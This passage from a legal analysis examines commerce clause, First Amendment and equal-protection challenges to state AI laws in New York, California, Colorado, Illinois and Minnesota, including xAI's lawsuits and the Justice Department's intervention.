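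They then compare AI developers with the pork producers. In *Ross*, Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a farmer could convert the whole farm to California's standard, keep a separate herd for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers, especially small ones, don't have these choices. A developer cannot write a safety protocol for only the New York part of a model. It also cannot reliably leave New York if its model is open source, because anyone can download the model and offer it to New Yorkers, even against the developer's wishes. Passing on the cost is also hard because the leading models have free versions, which have no price to raise.

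On the benefits side, Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that these laws make anyone safer. Their main examples are New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it stood before the governor signed it, and a California bill on automated decisions. Both would require procedures such as safety protocols or audits. They argue that a malicious developer could complete the paperwork and still release something harmful, and that a startup might neglect ordinary safety problems while it writes assessments of catastrophic ones. They would leave states free to punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, including fraud and discrimination.

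The argument about open-source models is the strongest, because the developer loses control of where people use the model. The argument about free products is weaker. Four justices in *Ross* thought harm to a firm's favored "methods of operation" was not a substantial burden, and Perault and Ramaswamy accept that a judge might see free access the same way.

In a follow-up paper, *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that judges almost never have good data on what a state AI law costs or achieves. They also find no answer in the cases to whether a law that costs $3 for every $1 of benefit would be "clearly excessive". They want governments to collect better evidence. Until someone does, the lack of data mostly helps the states, because challengers must show that the burden is excessive.

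### Who should judge the safety benefits

Bullock replies that Andreessen Horowitz is asking judges to overrule a policy decision. New York's legislature thought the RAISE Act would make people safer, and he doubts that a federal court would substitute its own view. He also notes that the only local interest in *Pike* was the reputation of Arizona's growers, and that the Court expressly distinguished "state legislation in the field of safety".

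Bullock supports this with a passage from *Ross* in which Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. Only Thomas and Barrett joined that part of the opinion, so it is not a holding of the Court. Judges have also sometimes scrutinized a state's safety claims. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer trucks after trial evidence showed that they were about as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa allowed.

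But Iowa lost because of extensive evidence about trucks, which had been on other states' roads for years. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether published safety protocols prevent AI disasters. Bullock is probably right that most judges would defer to the legislature without such evidence, though a challenger with good evidence could do better than he suggests.

### Whether firms can tailor AI to each state

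The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* disputes the claim that companies must apply one state's rule to everyone. In 1997 a federal court in New York blocked a state law on adult material online because website owners had no practical way to tell New York readers from anyone else. The essay argues that this reasoning is out of date because companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Paxton* was a free-speech case and does not decide how the commerce clause applies, but the essay is right that companies can adjust many AI products by state.

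Elon Musk's company xAI has already tailored a product to one state's law. Minnesota banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, with fines of $500,000 per violation from August 2026. xAI sued and told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Its chatbot Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the judge let the state enforce the law in September (Ticong, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026). An appeals court temporarily blocked the law in October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). That order sets no precedent on interstate commerce because the suit relies only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

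The Harvard essay's reply does not apply to a state law that dictates how a developer trains its model. A developer can add a filter for users in one state, but training a second model for them on different data could cost as much as training the first.

That still might not be enough for the developer to win. The pork producers in *Ross* similarly argued that a farmer may have to raise the whole pig to California's standard because packers cut up each animal and sell the pieces in many states. Five justices thought the resulting burden could be substantial, but the producers lost.

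Many state rules for developers also require documents rather than a particular way of training. Because a developer builds only one model, it can write one safety framework and publish it for the whole country, which keeps the cost down. The cost would rise if two states had incompatible requirements. Arkansas once required straight mudguards on trucks, and in 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* left open how courts should treat such conflicts today.

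### Three laws under the test

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Because of that threshold, much of Andreessen Horowitz's argument about startups does not apply to the act. The threshold also means that most of the companies covered are based outside New York, but this is not discrimination in itself. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil refiners running gas stations, even though the state had no refiners and the whole burden fell on out-of-state companies.

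The better objection is that state AI laws may regulate conduct outside the state. In June 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices (Eighth Circuit, *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, 2025). The law controlled what manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states if the drugs eventually reached a Minnesota patient. So a version of the rule against regulating other states' commerce survives *Ross*, at least for price controls. Kevin Frazier argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) that state AI laws may break this rule, which he derives from several parts of the Constitution.

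A large developer that sells its model directly to New Yorkers is in a weaker position than those drug manufacturers. New York is setting conditions on business done in New York, much as California did with pork, even if the developer's engineers work in San Francisco. The drug case would better help a developer that had no dealings with New York but whose open model someone else offered there. The burden looks modest under Pike balancing, since Bullock says that frontier developers already write and publish the kind of safety protocols that California's similar law requires. The RAISE Act would probably survive, though a law that let New York stop a model's release nationwide would be much harder to defend.

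Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate. The law is close to the kind that Perault and Ramaswamy accept. An employer can give the notice, or turn off the software, for Illinois jobs without changing anything elsewhere, and states have regulated discrimination at work for decades. A challenge would be stronger if the law also made the software's developer retrain its model, or if it covered applicants for jobs in other states. Without such provisions, a company would struggle to show a substantial burden.

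Suppose a state required an expensive safety audit for every AI model sold there, except those built by companies headquartered in the state. Bullock uses a similar example of a law that would probably be unconstitutional. A court would not need Pike balancing, because the law discriminates openly. The state would have to explain why a local company's model is safe without an audit when an identical model from another state is not, and a good explanation is hard to imagine. The state could avoid the problem by exempting all small developers, wherever they are based, unless a challenger showed that the size limit was a pretext for favoring local firms.

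### No ruling yet, and Congress's power to authorize state laws

No court appears to have ruled on a Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law as of early December 2026. xAI's suit against Colorado included such a claim, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, but within weeks Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and it later replaced the law. If the Justice Department brings its own case, it may face a preliminary objection. A series of posts on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that courts should refuse to hear many Commerce Clause suits brought by the department. That objection would not apply to a suit by a company that has to pay the compliance costs.

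Congress could also make these disputes irrelevant by authorizing the state laws. It did this for insurance in 1945, when it declared that state regulation and taxation of the industry was in the public interest. The following year the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that only out-of-state insurers had to pay, which would normally have been plain discrimination. If Congress did the same for AI, even the invented audit law would survive a commerce challenge, though not necessarily an equal-protection one.

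Congress can permit states to burden interstate commerce, but courts require that permission to be unmistakably clear. The Senate's vote against the moratorium does not meet this standard, because declining to ban state laws is different from authorizing them. A federal law that preempted some state AI rules and left the others alone might not meet it either. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving the states' "lawful authority" over electricity exports did not protect a New Hampshire order that kept cheap hydroelectric power for the state's own residents. The 2025 order similarly describes the child-safety laws that its proposed bill would spare as "otherwise lawful". If Congress enacted that wording, a company could still challenge those laws under the dormant commerce clause.

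## Free-speech and equal-protection challenges to state AI laws

Congress can authorize a state to burden interstate commerce, but it cannot authorize a state to violate the freedom of speech or deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Both guarantees bind the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. xAI has invoked them in three lawsuits challenging a California law on disclosing training data, a Colorado law on discriminatory outcomes, and Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images.

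### How courts apply the First Amendment

A court first asks whether the law regulates speech at all. States can regulate conduct even when it involves words. The Supreme Court has said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a speech law just because it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. The Court has not decided whether a language model's output is anyone's speech.

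If the law does regulate speech, the court asks whether it does so based on content. A ban on a particular message is content-based, unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume. An order to say something specific is also content-based, which is why compelled disclosure raises a First Amendment problem. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny and rarely survive it. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection.

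| Test | When it usually applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws, and commercial speech under *Central Hudson* (1980) | Advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual disclosures in commercial speech | Require only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, reasonably related to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

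The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that test. California had ordered clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies now argue that even a factual disclosure falls outside the lenient test if its subject is contested. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. Some judges would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct deceptive advertising,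 but this is still a minority view.

A company can bring an as-applied challenge, which asks the court to protect only that company, or a facial challenge, which asks it to strike down the law for everyone. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) shows how hard a facial challenge is to win. Trade groups had challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had mostly considered the platforms' main feeds and had not considered how the laws affected other services, such as direct messages. A facial challenge under the First Amendment succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh its constitutional ones". Few companies will have the evidence to show this for a new AI law that covers many products.

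### Training data in California

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted work or personal information. xAI sued, saying the law forced it to speak and to reveal trade secrets.

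On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training-data disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces most of his free-speech reasoning. xAI argued that the law was an attempt to change what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found no support for this in the statute and noted that the language about bias came from a labor group that had backed the bill. He concluded that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the required summaries of training data help people choose between models. Before relying on a model, for instance, someone might want to know whether it had learned from certain medical data.

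That conclusion meant strict scrutiny did not apply, but Bernal did not apply *Zauderer* either. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He applied *Central Hudson* and held that xAI had shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is not enough for an injunction. Evidence might still show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than is necessary.

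That second point may be awkward for California because a vaguer summary threatens trade secrets less but also tells readers less. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may learn which dataset to check but not whether it contains a particular drawing. Still, *Central Hudson* does not require a perfect disclosure, and at least some customers could probably use this one.

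xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answered that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for stronger speech protections, supports a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November.

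The Ninth Circuit decided a related case about two California climate laws on 9 November. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that the requirements to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably violate the First Amendment.

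California's AB 2013 seems less exposed to a First Amendment challenge because it requires developers to disclose facts about their own products. The safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are more exposed, as are SB 53's required disclosures about how developers assess and reduce risks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required them to "opine on" harmful content. In another case that year, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handle subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies. By that reasoning, a state is safer requiring a developer to publish its own safety policy than requiring its opinion on how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

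### Discriminatory outcomes in Colorado

Colorado's original Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It applied to major decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. It also required notices and bias assessments, according to Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. The legislature had already postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026 when xAI sued on 9 April.

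xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression". According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that the act would force it to change its training data and system prompts (a model's standing instructions) to suit the state's views on fairness and race. It cited *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. It also cited *Moody*, where the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice and arrangement of other people's posts as expression.

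This theory fits a chatbot that discusses politics better than it fits software that scores tenants. In *303 Creative*, both sides agreed that the designer's websites would be expressive. A landlord who buys a risk score is not paying for xAI's opinions, and a state can forbid the landlord to discriminate with it. *Moody* also helps less than it first appears to, because Justice Barrett wondered in a concurrence whether a platform that leaves its moderation decisions to AI is still expressing anything. xAI had a better argument against the bias assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold think disclosure laws are harder to defend when they require judgments about possible bias instead of facts.

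### The Justice Department's equal-protection theory

The Justice Department asked to join xAI's suit on 24 April, and the judge allowed it the same day. The department's complaint relied entirely on the Equal Protection Clause, according to the local outlet Rocky Mountain Voice, and did not adopt xAI's free-speech argument. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the department intervene in equal-protection cases that it certifies as important to the public.

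The Equal Protection Clause subjects nearly all government use of race to strict scrutiny, and the Supreme Court relied on it in 2023 to end race-conscious college admissions. It also limits distinctions by sex, though less strictly. The Justice Department argued that a developer who must prevent the "risk" of unequal outcomes has to use race and sex when building its model (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). It argued that Colorado was therefore forcing companies to discriminate.

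That conclusion depends on how a developer fixes the problem. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history and so rejects more women than men. The developer could add points to every woman's score, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. It could instead stop counting the gaps, which would apply one rule to everyone. The developer would need data on applicants' sex to notice the problem, but collecting statistics is very different from scoring people by sex. The department's theory is strongest when no neutral change would work and the law still requires a more even result. A duty of reasonable care does not obviously require a more even result in that situation.

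The theory would also threaten much older laws. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read federal employment law to restrict practices that disadvantage one group without a good business reason, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. If Colorado may not make companies consider unequal results, Congress probably may not either. Some judges might accept that consequence. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 of a coming "war between disparate impact and equal protection", but the Court has not held such laws unconstitutional.

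Barnes & Thornburg notes that the department also accused Colorado of authorizing discrimination. That charge fits the original act's exemption from its definition of discrimination for companies that used AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This argument is better because the state wrote the distinction into the law. But a court that agreed could strike the exemption and leave the rest of the act intact.

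Colorado does not appear to have answered these claims in court. It paused enforcement instead, and by July the legislature had replaced the act with S.B. 26-189. Gibson (2026) reports that *xAI v. Weiser* was still open on 1 June, but the court does not seem to have ruled on the constitutional claims since. Courts normally treat a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so xAI and the department would probably have to challenge the new act. If the new act relies on existing civil-rights law, as Moriarty says, they would have to explain why rules that already bind employers and lenders become unconstitutional when a company uses AI.

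### Fake nude images in Minnesota

Minnesota's law comes closest to a direct ban on a kind of AI output. It applies when a tool alters or generates an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original image did not show, and the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. One woman told legislators that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had made such images of her and more than 80 other women.

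The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), argued that the ban regulates conduct because it prohibits a feature of a tool. xAI itself calls its image generator, Grok Imagine, a tool. The state compared the ban to a federal law against devices that break copy protection, which an appeals court has treated as a regulation of conduct. The Minnesota law exempts images that take substantial human skill, so people may still make the same picture in Photoshop.

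xAI replied that the law depends on what the picture shows, and on this point it probably has the better argument. Nobody can tell whether Grok Imagine has broken the law without looking at the image. That points to strict scrutiny, though Minnesota could still win. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without consent, so the main dispute is whether the ban covers too much.

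xAI objected that the law makes no exception for art, journalism or consenting adults, and that it punishes companies even if they forbid such images and enforce the rule. It would prefer laws against sharing the images, such as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. Minnesota answered that those laws work only after the harm is done, and that more than half of victims do not know who made the image. It also said the realism requirement exempts satire. That seems too quick, since a viewer might believe that a politician's bare chest is real and still see that the scene is a joke.

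Minnesota has helpful precedents. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, upheld a conviction for putting a real child's face into a sexual image, even under strict scrutiny. Minnesota's own supreme court used the same test in 2020 to uphold a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. But both cases involved people who distributed images, while the new ban applies as soon as a tool makes one.

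*Moody* is another obstacle for xAI because the company's main challenge is facial. The state can point to many lawful applications of the ban, including to sexual images of real children. By its own count, xAI had alerted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 times in 2026, and it offered no comparable figure for protected images. A narrower claim about satire or consenting adults would have a better chance.

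The trial judge, Donovan Frank, reached none of these questions. The governor had signed the law on 7 May, but xAI did not sue until 27 July, five days before the law took effect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Frank denied emergency relief and wrote that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that on 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction for much the same reason and found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

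Recent Eighth Circuit cases supported his approach. In February 2026 that court refused to block a Minnesota law on election deepfakes because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). xAI had waited less than three months. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the nudification ban during xAI's appeal, in a one-sentence order without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider the likely merits before granting such an order, so it is mildly encouraging for xAI. But it is unclear whether the judges doubted the law itself or only disagreed with Frank about the delay.

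### The same limits on Congress and the FTC

A court that finds a First Amendment violation normally blocks only the offending provision, as long as the rest of the law can work without it. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling blocked only part of a statute. If xAI won its case against AB 2013, California's other AI laws would remain in force, but companies could cite the decision to challenge similar disclosure requirements.

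AI companies could also use the free-speech argument against federal disclosure rules. Congress can replace a state's disclosure rule with an identical national one, but if the First Amendment forbids the state rule, it forbids the federal one too. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the FTC set disclosure requirements for the data used to train major models. That bill and the catastrophic-risk disclosures in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would both be open to the same challenge. Defeating state disclosure laws on free-speech grounds would therefore make it harder for Congress to enact the national standard that many companies say they want.

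The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy, which treats undisclosed steering of a model's answers as deception, faces a similar objection. Critics including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, say it would make the agency a judge of what is accurate. The FTC will likely rely on *Central Hudson*, which expressly excludes misleading commercial claims from First Amendment protection. If a company advertises that its software ranks job applicants only by experience and then secretly adjusts the rankings by age, the agency can punish the false advertisement without deciding how anyone should rank applicants.

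That reply is weaker when a company has made no specific promise and the FTC relies on an implied promise of accuracy. To show that a chatbot's answer about the causes of poverty broke that promise, officials might have to decide which answer is accurate. The chatbot's answer is also not itself an advertisement. The Court said in *Moody* that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", and the same principle binds a federal agency.

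The FTC could say that it only wants disclosure, and *Zauderer* originally allowed required disclosures to correct deception. But a company might reasonably refuse to describe its efforts against bias as a departure from accuracy, since that is a contested opinion and *NIFLA* makes such opinions hard to compel. The company could also use xAI's argument against Colorado that training a model is expression, which would apply equally when the FTC wants different answers.
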